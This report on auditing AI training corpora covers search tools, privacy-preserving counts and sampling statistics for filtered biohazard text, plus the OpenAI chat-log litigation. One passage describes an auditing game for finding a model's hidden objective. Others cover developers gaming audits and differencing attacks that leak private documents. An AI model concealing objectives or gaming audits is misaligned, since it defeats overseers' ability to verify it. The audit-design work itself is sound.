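
The fastest tools look for exact strings. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All the places where a phrase occurs are next to each other in that list, so a computer can count them without reading the corpus. Counting a phrase in trillion-token data takes about 20 milliseconds. The original index was several times the size of the text, but *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed it to 44% of the text's size.

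An exact search misses text with small changes in wording. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) report that "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, while "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. Their tool also finds phrases with a word replaced, added or dropped. They searched the corpus for 2,564 questions from tests used to evaluate AI models. Exact search flagged 338 questions, and the new tool flagged another 36, of which they confirmed 29 as real matches by reading them. The tool still works word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

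TF-IDF does not account for word order or synonyms. An auditor can partly compensate with a longer list of terms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for biological hazards, used a language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from scientific papers. A blocklist of those terms had a recall of 98% on documents standing in for hazardous ones, compared with 57% to 79% for the one-word queries above. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another that included more ordinary web pages. The list would probably do worse on hazardous text written in a less academic style.

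Semantic search relies even less on exact wording. It turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A query about *Bacillus subtilis* might find a recipe for natto, a Japanese dish of soybeans fermented by that bacterium, even if the recipe never named it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used semantic search to look through training data for Olmo 3, an open model, for material equivalent to test questions in content but not in wording. They then checked whether the usual methods for removing test questions from training data would have caught it. Most of those methods compare strings, and no single one caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The comparison favours semantic search, however, because they had used it to find the duplicates and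 could not count the ones it missed.

Texts with similar vectors often share only a topic, so the researchers had a language model grade the closest matches. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the grader recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent duplicates. It missed up to 30% of the pairs in which one task contained the other, and it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. An auditor could skip the search and have such a grader read every document, if somebody paid for the computing.

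| Method | Amount of text | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings (Xu and colleagues) | 46 terabytes | 50 days to build the index on one machine, or 19 hours on 75; then under half a second to count a short string |
| Similar phrases (Yoneda and colleagues) | 1.4 trillion tokens (6.7 terabytes) | 54 hours to build the index; then under 0.3 seconds for 95% of queries |
| Semantic search (Spiesberger and colleagues) | 260 gigabytes | Two days on eight H100 processors to compute the vectors |

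The same eight processors would take about 52 days to compute vectors for all of FineWeb-Edu at the rate in the last row. That is practical for a developer with thousands of processors.

Having a large model read every document would be expensive. *IdeaLens* (2026), which uses language models to detect AI-generated ideas in long pieces of writing, reports costs of $0.018 to $0.06 per document of about 1,000 words. Grading text for hazards is a different task, but if the price per document were similar, grading Reflection's 97 billion documents would cost between $1.7 billion and $5.8 billion.

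Small models need far less computing power. *TaxCE* (2026), a system for sorting documents into topics, processed a million documents in under ten hours on one mid-range graphics processor, with a small model doing most of the reading. At that speed, a thousand such processors would need about 40 days for 97 billion documents. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) kept much of a larger model's judgement by training a small model on its labels. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, labelled about 100 million web pages, and a sample of those labels was used to train a model with half a billion parameters that ran 50 times faster. An auditor could prepare a small hazard classifier this way in advance and submit it through PySyft, so that the larger model reads only the documents that score highest.

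### The auditing game

Access to training data may also help auditors understand a model's behaviour. The most frequently cited evidence is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. According to the summary in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only send prompts and read replies through an API did not.

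This result fits the view that searching the data helps, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Either the weights or the data alone could have been enough, and the teams consisted of different people. A cleaner experiment would add teams with only the weights and teams with only the data, and would repeat the game with several models.

In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to a model's internals was decisive for detecting answers that a developer had tampered with, while more queries and computing power mattered most for estimating a model's fairness. The "data" in their title means the number of queries an auditor can make, so these experiments do not show the value of seeing the model's training data.

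This uncertainty matters less for a filtering claim, which is about the corpus and not about the model's behaviour.

### How answers give away the data

Counts contain no text, but two counts that are harmless separately can reveal a private fact when compared. Suppose an auditor asks how many documents mention a certain psychiatric drug and gets 5,318. The auditor then asks how many mention the drug but not Jane Roe, and gets 5,317. The auditor now knows that exactly one document mentions both, which makes this a differencing attack. By repeating both queries with different words added, the auditor could work out much of what that document says about her.

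The same trick can reveal commercial secrets. If the auditor leaves out one publisher's web address instead of a person's name, the difference is the number of that publisher's documents in the corpus.

Search engines can leak even more when they return relevance scores. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows how an attacker who can add documents to an index can use those scores to approximately reconstruct hidden documents.

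#### Minimum counts, budgets and reviewers

A simple precaution is to withhold any count below some minimum, say 10. Rare phrases are the riskiest, because they can identify the document they came from. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) uses a similar rule, flagging phrases that appear in fewer than a set number of documents so they can be reworded. But both answers in the Jane Roe example are far above 10, so this minimum would not have stopped the attack. It would also hinder the audit, because an auditor of a filtered corpus hopes to find zero and needs to tell zero from nine.

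The developer can also limit the number of queries. PySyft can cap how often a program runs, but one program can return thousands of counts, so the cap has to apply to the numbers released. A low cap makes it harder to reconstruct a whole document, but it still allows differencing, which needs only two numbers. It also hinders an auditor who needs several attempts to find the right search terms.

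A human reviewer can notice that two requests differ by one name, but doing so reliably requires comparing each request with all the earlier ones, including those from other auditors who might share their answers. The reviewer also has to watch for code that hides text inside a number. A program that returns a score to 15 decimal places could use most of those digits to encode a few letters from a document.

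#### Adding noise

Differential privacy replaces the reviewer's judgement with a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one document were missing. Formally, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two corpora *D* and *D′* that differ by one document, and any set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

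A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing a document changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.65.

For counts, the usual method is to draw noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most the protected item can change the answer. One document changes a count by at most 1, so the scale is 1/0.5 = 2, and the noise stays within 6 of zero 95% of the time. An auditor who gets 5,318 give or take 6 knows the count closely enough for practical purposes, but can no longer tell whether one document mentions Jane Roe.

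The protection weakens as the auditor asks more questions. If the developer added fresh noise each time, the average of 400 answers to the same question would usually be within 0.3 of the truth. The developer therefore has to set a total for ε and subtract the ε used by each answer. With a total of 5, the auditor could get ten counts at ε = 0.5, or 500 counts at ε = 0.01 with noise of scale 100 in each.

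*Differentially Private Substring and Document Counting with Near-Optimal Error* (Bernardini, Bille and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prepare noisy counts for every possible string in advance, under a single ε, so that each query adds no further privacy loss. The maximum error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the longest document, so a corpus that contains whole books would need a lot of noise. The time to build the general version grows with the square of the number of documents, which rules it out for billions of documents. A version for strings of one fixed length is much faster to build but has a slightly weaker guarantee.

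All these figures assume that the developer wants to protect one document at a time, which may not be enough. Popular texts appear on the web in many copies, and noise of scale 2 will not hide a text that appears 500 times. A publisher would want protection for everything it supplied. *Differentially Private n-gram Extraction* (2021) similarly protects all of a user's texts together.

For a publisher with 10,000 documents in the corpus, Δ could be as high as 10,000. At ε = 0.5 the scale is then 20,000, and the auditor can expect errors of up to 60,000 in either direction. This would hide most of the counts an auditor needs. If the true number of documents on a dangerous technique were 250, the answer might be 31,000 or −12,000, and the auditor could not tell it from the answer for a corpus with no such documents. Only very large totals would remain useful, such as an estimate of 24 million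 hazardous documents, where an error of 60,000 hardly matters.

The developer could reduce the noise by counting at most 10 documents from any publisher in each answer. This would lower the noise scale to 20, but the count would be far too low if most of the hazardous documents came from one journal.

Differential privacy also does little to protect some of the developer's own secrets. It hides individual documents but reveals accurate totals, and a competitor might most want to know a total, such as the share of the corpus that is computer code. Someone at the developer would still have to decide which queries to allow.

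### The auditor's secrets

Reviewing the auditor's code protects the developer, but it also shows the developer exactly what the auditor is looking for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside evaluation cannot be fully trusted unless both sides can keep secrets. They describe a mutual privacy problem, which exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private something the other needs to know. In a corpus search, the auditor needs the text, which the developer wants to hide. The developer needs to see the search terms to check that the code is safe, but the auditor wants to keep them secret.

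Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why an evaluator might want to keep test material secret. Material that reaches a developer can end up in its training data, which makes the test worthless. Some material is dangerous in itself, as a government's list of terms for finding weapons-related text may well be. A developer that knows the test can also prepare for it. They compare this to Volkswagen, which fitted some cars with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. Outside the test, the software let emission controls underperform.

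Cheating on a corpus search would be simpler. A commitment made in advance would expose a developer that deleted the matching documents, but the developer would still learn the search terms. It could add them to the blocklist for its next model, removing some hazardous text but leaving the rest. An auditor who reused the terms would then get a misleadingly clean result.

Bucknall and colleagues name OpenMined's query system as an example of the problem, because the owner has to view and approve all the audit code. They consider three remedies: a neutral intermediary who sees everything, cryptography, and secure enclaves. An intermediary needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic work that would let an evaluator confirm that a developer was not recording the evaluator's queries.

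Bucknall and colleagues also discuss the case for openness, since outsiders can't judge an evaluator's work if they can't see how it is done. They suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators instead. Developers may also be able to improve a test they are allowed to see. After the non-profit ARC (now METR) audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather have developers tell evaluators more about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows.

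The case for keeping the auditor's search terms secret seems stronger when the auditor is searching a corpus. The developer can help by explaining how it stores and formats its data, without seeing the terms.

Beers and Toner reported in 2025 that OpenMined was developing features to let researchers keep their code private as well as their data. According to OpenMined's undated documentation for a newer tool, the data owner still inspects each job before approving it, as in PySyft.

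Beers and Toner describe a trial that did part of this. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used a secure enclave to test a model on biology questions, with an old public model and a public set of questions as stand-ins. The setup hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute, but Anthropic could still read the code that put the questions to the model.

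A corpus search could use the same division. The developer would approve a short program that counts the documents matching any entry on a list, and the auditor would load the list into the enclave without showing it to anyone. The developer's reviewers could not tell whether the list named pathogens or publishers, so the developer would have to prevent leaks by restricting what the program returns.

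## Samples drawn by the auditor

To estimate how much hazardous text remains, whatever its wording, an auditor can read documents drawn at random. A laboratory protocol in Russian is as likely to be drawn as one in textbook English. The share of hazardous documents in the sample estimates the share in the corpus, and the auditor can calculate how far off that estimate is likely to be. A keyword search allows no such calculation, because the auditor doesn't know what share of the hazardous documents in the developer's data the search finds.

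Random sampling is a poor way to find any one document. A random sample of 3,000 documents from a corpus of 400 million has about a 1 in 133,000 chance of including a given document. An auditor who is worried about a particular paper should search for it, and use a sample to estimate how much other hazardous text is left.

### The rule of three

Most samples from a well-filtered corpus will contain nothing hazardous, so the auditor needs to know what a clean sample rules out. If a share *r* of the retained set is hazardous, a randomly drawn document is harmless with probability 1 − *r*. The chance that all *n* documents in a sample are harmless is

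(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*rn*),

and the approximation is very close when *r* is small. The auditor then looks for the rate at which a clean sample would be a one-in-20 fluke. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an auditor checks *n* random documents and finds no hits, the 95% upper bound on the residual rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no hits would occur less than 5% of the time.

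The researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* filtered a corpus of more than 400 million documents. For a retained set of 400 million, the rule gives these figures:

| Documents read, none hazardous | Upper bound on the residual rate | Hazardous documents that could remain | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40,000 | 500 hours |
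| 300,000 | 0.001% | 4,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 400 | 50,000 hours |

A developer could truthfully announce that outside experts had read 3,000 random documents and found nothing. The corpus could still contain 400,000 hazardous ones.

The upper bound on the rate of hazardous documents depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so the number of hazardous documents it allows grows with the corpus. If an auditor drew 300,000 documents from Reflection's pool of 97 billion web documents and found none hazardous, the bound would allow 970,000 hazardous documents in the pool.

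If the auditor finds any hits, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One hit among 300,000 documents therefore raises the bound from 4,000 to about 6,300. The auditor has to fix *n* before reading anything. If the developer can ask for a fresh sample after a bad one and report only the clean one, the bound no longer holds with 95% confidence.

### When the grader makes mistakes

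Few audits could pay experts to read 300,000 documents, so a language model would probably have to grade them first. Suppose one document in 100,000 is hazardous and the grader wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. That error rate is optimistic, because the rate for Spiesberger and colleagues' grader was up to 5.5%, though on harder material.

A sample of 300,000 documents will contain about 3 hazardous ones, and the grader will wrongly flag about 300 harmless ones. An auditor who counted all 303 flagged documents as hazardous would estimate that the corpus of 400 million contains 404,000 hazardous documents, when the true number is 4,000.

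The auditor can't fix this by subtracting the 300 false alarms that the error rate predicts. The actual number varies by chance, typically by about 17 in either direction, which is several times the number of real hits. The auditor is also unlikely to know the error rate precisely enough. If it is 1.1 in 1,000 instead of 1, there will be 30 extra false alarms.

The solution is a second stage in which experts read everything the grader flagged. At ten minutes each, 303 documents take about 50 hours to read. Two experts can judge each document separately, using a definition of "hazardous" that the auditor and developer agreed on beforehand, and a third can settle disagreements. Because 99 of every 100 flagged documents are harmless, the experts may start marking documents harmless out of habit. The auditor can test for this by mixing in documents known to be hazardous.

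If the experts confirm three hits, the best estimate is that the corpus contains 4,000 hazardous documents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 800 to 11,700. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on only three documents.

Expert review removes false alarms but does not recover hazardous documents that the grader missed. If the grader catches a share *s* of the hazardous documents, a sample of *n* documents with no confirmed hits gives an upper bound of 3/(*sn*) on the hazardous fraction of the corpus. At *s* = 0.8, the 4,000 in the table becomes 5,000. The auditor can estimate *s* by running the grader on known hazardous documents, provided they resemble the ones in the corpus.

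### The elusion test

Lawyers have a standard way to estimate what a search missed, called an elusion test. Suppose a search of a company's million emails selects 50,000 as relevant to a lawsuit. The lawyers then read a random sample of the other 950,000. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

If 10 emails in a sample of 2,000 are relevant, the elusion rate is 0.5%, and the search missed about 4,750 relevant emails. If 40,000 of the 50,000 selected emails are relevant, the search had a recall of 40,000/44,750, or about 89%.

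When applied to a data filter, this test samples the documents the filter retained, which correspond to the lawyers' discard pile. It is easy to sample the filter's discarded documents by mistake, because lawyers discard the documents a search did not select, while a developer discards the ones its filter selected. The elusion rate is therefore the same as the residual rate.

The test needs a much larger sample when the target is rare. In the invented corpus of a million documents from the start of this report, the filter at the 0.8 threshold left 250 hazardous documents in the retained set. An auditor would have to draw about 40,000 documents to expect ten hits, compared with 2,000 for the lawyers. Hazardous text in a real corpus could be far rarer.

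### Sampling more heavily where the filter was unsure

An auditor can find more hazardous documents for the same effort by using the filter's scores, because a document that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be hazardous than one that scored near zero. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the retained set into groups by score, called strata, and draws a random sample from each, taking a larger share of the documents in the higher-scoring strata.

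The filter in *Deep Ignorance* suggests a natural division. Its blocklist approved around 90% of the documents, and the classifier scored only the rest. In an invented retained set of 400 million documents, the auditor might get these results:

| Stratum | Documents | Sample | Hits | Estimated hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored just below the threshold | 1 million | 20,000 | 40 | 2,000 |
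| Scored lower | 39 million | 30,000 | 1 | 1,300 |
| Never scored | 360 million | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 million | 100,000 | 41 | 3,300 |

For each stratum *h*, the auditor multiplies the share of hits in the sample by the number of documents in the stratum, then adds up the results:

estimated total = Σ *N*ₕ × (*x*ₕ / *n*ₕ),

where *N*ₕ is the number of documents in the stratum, *n*ₕ is the number sampled and *x*ₕ is the number of hits. The weighting is essential. Someone who ignored it would see 41 hits in 100,000 documents and estimate 164,000 hazardous documents in the corpus, about 50 times too many.

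A simple random sample of 100,000 documents from the same corpus would probably contain one hazardous document or none. From 41 hazardous documents, the auditor can see what sort of text the filter lets through, which could help the developer improve the filter.

But the stratified sample gives a weaker guarantee about the documents that nobody scored. By the rule of three, if all 50,000 documents sampled from that stratum are clean, the stratum could still contain up to 21,600 hazardous ones. A clean simple random sample would have put the limit for the whole corpus at 12,000. To lower the limit for the unscored stratum to 3,600, the auditor would need to read 300,000 documents from it. Stratifying therefore saves little work if the developer's worst mistakes are documents that its filter did not flag.

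If the filter's scores are poor, the estimate is less precise, but it stays unbiased as long as the auditor samples every stratum at random. The auditor could divide unscored documents into strata by language or by the scores of an independent classifier.

### Who controls the draw

This arithmetic assumes that every document had a known chance of selection. A developer that can influence the selection can make a bad corpus look clean without altering any documents.

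The auditor first needs a complete numbered list of the training documents. The auditor can compare its length with the number of documents and tokens that the developer reports for the training run. The list should also show how often the developer trained on each document, because developers often repeat text they consider valuable. The auditor and the developer must also agree on what counts as a document. If a 500-page book and a short web page each count as one document, they are equally likely to be drawn, and a reader who skims the book's first few pages has not checked most of it.

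A computer program then picks numbers from the list. It starts from a seed, a number that determines the sequence of picks, so anyone with the seed and the list can repeat the draw. The developer must not choose the seed alone, because it could try seeds until one gave a sample with no hazardous documents. If 300,000 documents are drawn from the corpus of 400 million, which has 4,000 hazardous documents, about 5% of seeds give such a sample. A developer that knows where the hazardous documents are would need to try only about 20 seeds to find one that does.

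The developer should fix the list before the seed is created, using a commitment of the kind explained in a later section. If it learns the seed first, it can work out which numbers will come up and put harmless documents there. Once the list is fixed, the two sides can create the seed together. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a fingerprint of it, then both reveal their numbers and add them up, so neither side can steer the sum. They could also agree in advance to use the result of a future public lottery.

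Some documents will be missing or unreadable, and the developer must not choose their replacements. The auditor can take the next numbers in the same random sequence, but should still report every missing document. For a cautious bound, the auditor counts each one as hazardous, which can raise the bound sharply when hazardous documents are rare. If only 10 documents out of 300,000 are missing and the rest are clean, the upper bound on hazardous documents in the corpus rises from 4,000 to about 22,600. This gives a developer that wants a good result a reason to find the missing files.

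### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers suing OpenAI in New York have fought with the company over almost all of these points, but the dispute was about users' conversations with ChatGPT rather than training data. The publishers inspected the training data in the sandbox described earlier. They wanted the conversations to see how often ChatGPT's answers reproduced their articles.

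#### Agreeing on a size

OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and must decompress them before it can search their text. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample. In a December 2025 brief to District Judge Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers' May 2025 proposal covered more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million but said they would keep requesting a larger sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

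The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. With 200 relevant conversations, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 14% of the rate. At the same rate, a sample of 120 million would contain 1,200 relevant conversations and cut the margin to about 6%. Twenty million was enough for a decent overall estimate, but it could leave very few relevant conversations for any one publisher or month.

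In August 2025 the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had picked using metadata that OpenAI had supplied months earlier. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the list as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample did not cover business, education or API customers, and it could not include conversations that OpenAI had already deleted.

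#### What the judges ordered

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI offered to search it for the publishers' text and hand over the matches. For the remaining conversations, more than 99.99% of the sample, it proposed using classifiers to describe how people used ChatGPT without revealing what they wrote. It argued that removing names and contact details would not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private.

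Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November and declined to reconsider in December. Stein, who upholds magistrates' decisions unless they are clearly wrong or contrary to law, upheld this one on January 5, 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, ABA Journal reported. The judges relied on three protections: the limit of 20 million, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order.

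The judges' reasons were legal. Wang found that conversations without any copied articles were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers competed with the publishers' work (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The ruling also had a statistical benefit. Under OpenAI's proposal, the publishers could have divided the number of matches by 20 million to get a rate, but could not have read the other conversations to see what the search missed. With the full sample, they could run an elusion test.

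The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI broke a promise. The publishers say OpenAI had agreed to hand over the sample and then reneged. OpenAI says the two sides had not yet discussed which conversations it would hand over. Wang wondered in a footnote why OpenAI had removed identifying details from all 20 million conversations if it never meant to produce them, and wrote that neither explanation she could think of boded well for the company. OpenAI replied that it always removes such details before analysing the content of conversations.

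#### The alleged substitutions

In a redacted sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI let more than a million of the conversations on their list be deleted, despite Wang's May 2025 order to preserve such data, and replaced them with others. They also cite an email from OpenAI's lawyers saying that the company had replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error".

The publishers put each group at 5% of the sample and say that OpenAI inserted over two million conversations of its own choosing. But 731,402 is only 3.7% of 20 million, so the total could exceed two million only if OpenAI also replaced almost 1.3 million deleted conversations.

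How much this matters depends on which conversations disappeared. At a hit rate of 0.001%, the 1.7 million replaced conversations would have contained about 17 hits if OpenAI lost them at random. If they were ten times as likely as the others to reproduce an article, they would have contained about 170, nearly as many as the rest of the sample. The publishers allege such a bias. They say the replacements left the sample short of conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question, and these are an obvious place to look for news text.

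OpenAI denies violating the preservation order, Moreno reported in August 2026. The company had also fought the order publicly, objecting on its website that the order covered even chats users had chosen to delete. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied, but this was not a finding of noncompliance.

#### Nineteen billion redactions

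OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, almost 1,000 per conversation. According to the hearing transcript that the News Plaintiffs quote, Wang said in January that OpenAI had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence.

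The publishers say the newer version still hides many of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search. OpenAI says it complied with the court's order, and that it removed or masked private information and tightly controlled access to protect its users.

Redaction doesn't change the size of a sample, but it lowers the recall of any search run on it. An auditor who searches for a publisher's name will miss it where OpenAI's tool has blanked it out, and will count the conversation as clean. The same could happen in a safety audit if a tool for hiding personal data also blanked out the names of chemicals or strains. The auditor could ask to read a small random part of the sample unredacted, in a secure room, and check whether the results differ.

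#### More conversations, but not a random sample

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. She put off a decision on sanctions the publishers had already requested, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The 88 million figure matches the combined size of two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that the publishers describe in their July motion.

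The 88 million extra conversations are more than four times as numerous as the original sample, but they cannot replace it. OpenAI opposed handing over such data partly on the grounds that it was unrepresentative and incomplete. The publishers themselves say that the two collections contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. OpenAI had assembled the collections for its own purposes, so a rate of copying calculated from them may be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole. They could still provide many individual examples of copying.

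As of November 2, 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the fair use question without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI therefore still has a lot at stake in what the conversations show.

### How many leftover documents matter

A sample can show that at most 4,000 hazardous documents remain, but someone has to decide whether 4,000 is too many. That depends on how much a model can learn from a small number of documents, and the evidence so far gives only a rough idea.

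*Deep Ignorance* offers some reassurance about the text that filters miss. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and tested them on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions related to biological risks. The models trained with the best filters did little better than guessing. The blocklist had a recall of 98%, so it must have let some relevant text through, but apparently too little to teach the models much.

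The researchers then trained the models built on filtered data further, using 300 million tokens from a collection of about 20,000 specialist papers. Scores rose but stayed below those of the model trained on unfiltered data, so at this model size even a large amount of relevant text did not fully make up for what the models had missed.

But the questions cover a whole field, and a malicious user might need only one fact. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A model trained on the same text once, among billions of others, may retain nothing from it, and the study did not test how few documents can teach a single fact. Bejan and Huebner warn that larger models may need very few, so the results for a 6.9-billion-parameter model do not establish a safe limit.

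The number of leftover documents is also a crude measure of danger. Four hundred of them could be copies of one vague news story, or each could contain a different step of a protocol. The experts in the second stage should record what a reader could learn from each hit and how many copies of it are in the corpus.

Once the two sides have agreed on a tolerable number *K*, the rule of three gives the sample they need. For 400 million documents, it is 1.2 billion divided by *K*:

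| Hazardous documents tolerated | Clean documents needed | False alarms at one in 1,000 | Expert time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60,000 | 60 | 10 hours |
| 4,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 100 | 12 million | 12,000 | 2,000 hours |
| 10 | 120 million | 120,000 | 20,000 hours |

A small team with a good grader could easily carry out an audit that tolerates 4,000 hazardous documents. Lowering that limit to 100 would take one expert about a year, or proportionally less with a grader that raises fewer false alarms. Lowering it to 10 would require grading nearly a third of the corpus, and the auditor might as well grade all of it. The result would then depend mainly on how many hazardous documents the grader misses.

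## Inspecting the filter and what it removed

A sample of the retained set shows roughly how much hazardous text got through a filter, but often not why. The blocklist may lack words from a particular language, the threshold may be too high, or the developer may have added a batch of documents without filtering it. To tell these faults apart, an auditor needs the filter, the records of its decisions and the documents it removed.

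### What an auditor could ask for

| Item | What the auditor learns from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition of the hazard | Which topics the developer meant to remove, and how it treats borderline text | Whether the filter follows the definition |
| Blocklist | Topics, languages and spellings that the first stage cannot detect | How many hazardous documents use other words |
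| Filter classifier | The score of any document the auditor tries | Its errors on text unlike the auditor's documents |
| Labelled examples | The kinds of text the classifier learned from, and who labelled them | Whether the corpus resembles them |
| Threshold | How much harmless text the developer was willing to lose | Almost everything, without the classifier |
| Decision logs | Which stage passed, escalated or removed each document | Whether the logs match what happened |
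| Discarded set | The filter's precision, and which harmless subjects it removed | What the filter missed |

A developer has little use for the data its filter removes and may delete some of it to save storage before the auditor arrives. The auditor should therefore ask the developer, before filtering begins, to keep it.

### A filter with a published design

The most detailed public account of a hazard filter comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They filtered out what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology related to weapons but harmless enough to study openly.

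The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is usually described as sending a document to a classifier if it contains two or more listed terms. But one sentence in the paper implies that more than two are needed, and an illustration shows a line of public-health advice being sent to the classifier with only one. The threshold could affect millions of documents, and an auditor would find out which one was used by reading the code.

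The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million of 410 million. The researchers then trained their models further on a smaller collection of 89 million documents with more science in it, where the blocklist flagged 9.36%. They compared two main filters:

| | First stage of training | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Removed every flagged document (8.42%) | Removed every flagged document (9.36%) |
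| Weak filter | Removed every flagged document (8.42%) | Removed flagged documents that the classifier also scored as hazardous (4.96%) |

In this design the classifier makes the filter more lenient, because its only effect is to keep documents that the blocklist alone would have removed. It kept almost half of them. A developer that advertises a "two-stage filter with a machine-learning classifier" may therefore remove less than one that uses only a word list.

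#### The classifier and its threshold

The classifier is a copy of ModernBERT-Large, a small model for reading text, that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. These included scientific papers that experts had chosen. A language model rewrote some of the papers as lectures, articles and exams so that the training data would include more than academic prose. A larger language model labelled a set of web pages, which were also included.

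The classifier reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. A book therefore has many more chances to be flagged than a short web page.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the later data. They also tried 0.5, which removed 2.02%. About 2.6 million documents in the later collection scored between those two thresholds, and a developer could have kept or dropped all of them without changing its description of the filter.

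#### What the filter cost

The weak filter added 0.61% to the computing power used for training, and using the classifier in both stages raised this to 0.83%. About half of that 0.83% was used to generate the rewritten papers, a step an auditor would not need to repeat. Running the finished classifier over both collections added only about 0.25%.

Filtering compares less favorably with training when measured in processor time. The complete filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. An auditor would still need only a few processor-hours to re-run such a filter on a million documents.

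#### What it removed

The researchers read a few random documents that the weak filter had removed. Many were biomedical papers, which the filter was meant to remove. Others were a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The researchers conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

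An auditor could have predicted some of these mistakes from the filter's documents. The instructions for the model that labelled web pages told it to label borderline text as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about Covid. Another set of instructions told a model to keep words the pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", off the blocklist, but the 100 terms printed in the paper include "coronaviruses".

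### Why the developer's test scores are not enough

The blocklist's published recall of 98% was measured on documents from sources that favoured it. The researchers took its terms from one part of a collection of scientific papers and tested them on another part, along with rewritten versions of those papers.

They also ran a second test that added web pages, but they took those pages from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The published precision and recall are consistent with this, since they imply that the blocklist flagged practically all of the roughly 7,700 added pages. The second test could therefore reveal harmless web pages that the blocklist flags, but not hazardous ones that it misses.

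The appendix gives no precision or recall for the classifier. The researchers did not measure either filter's errors on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They infer from the finished models' limited knowledge of the filtered topic that recall was high enough.

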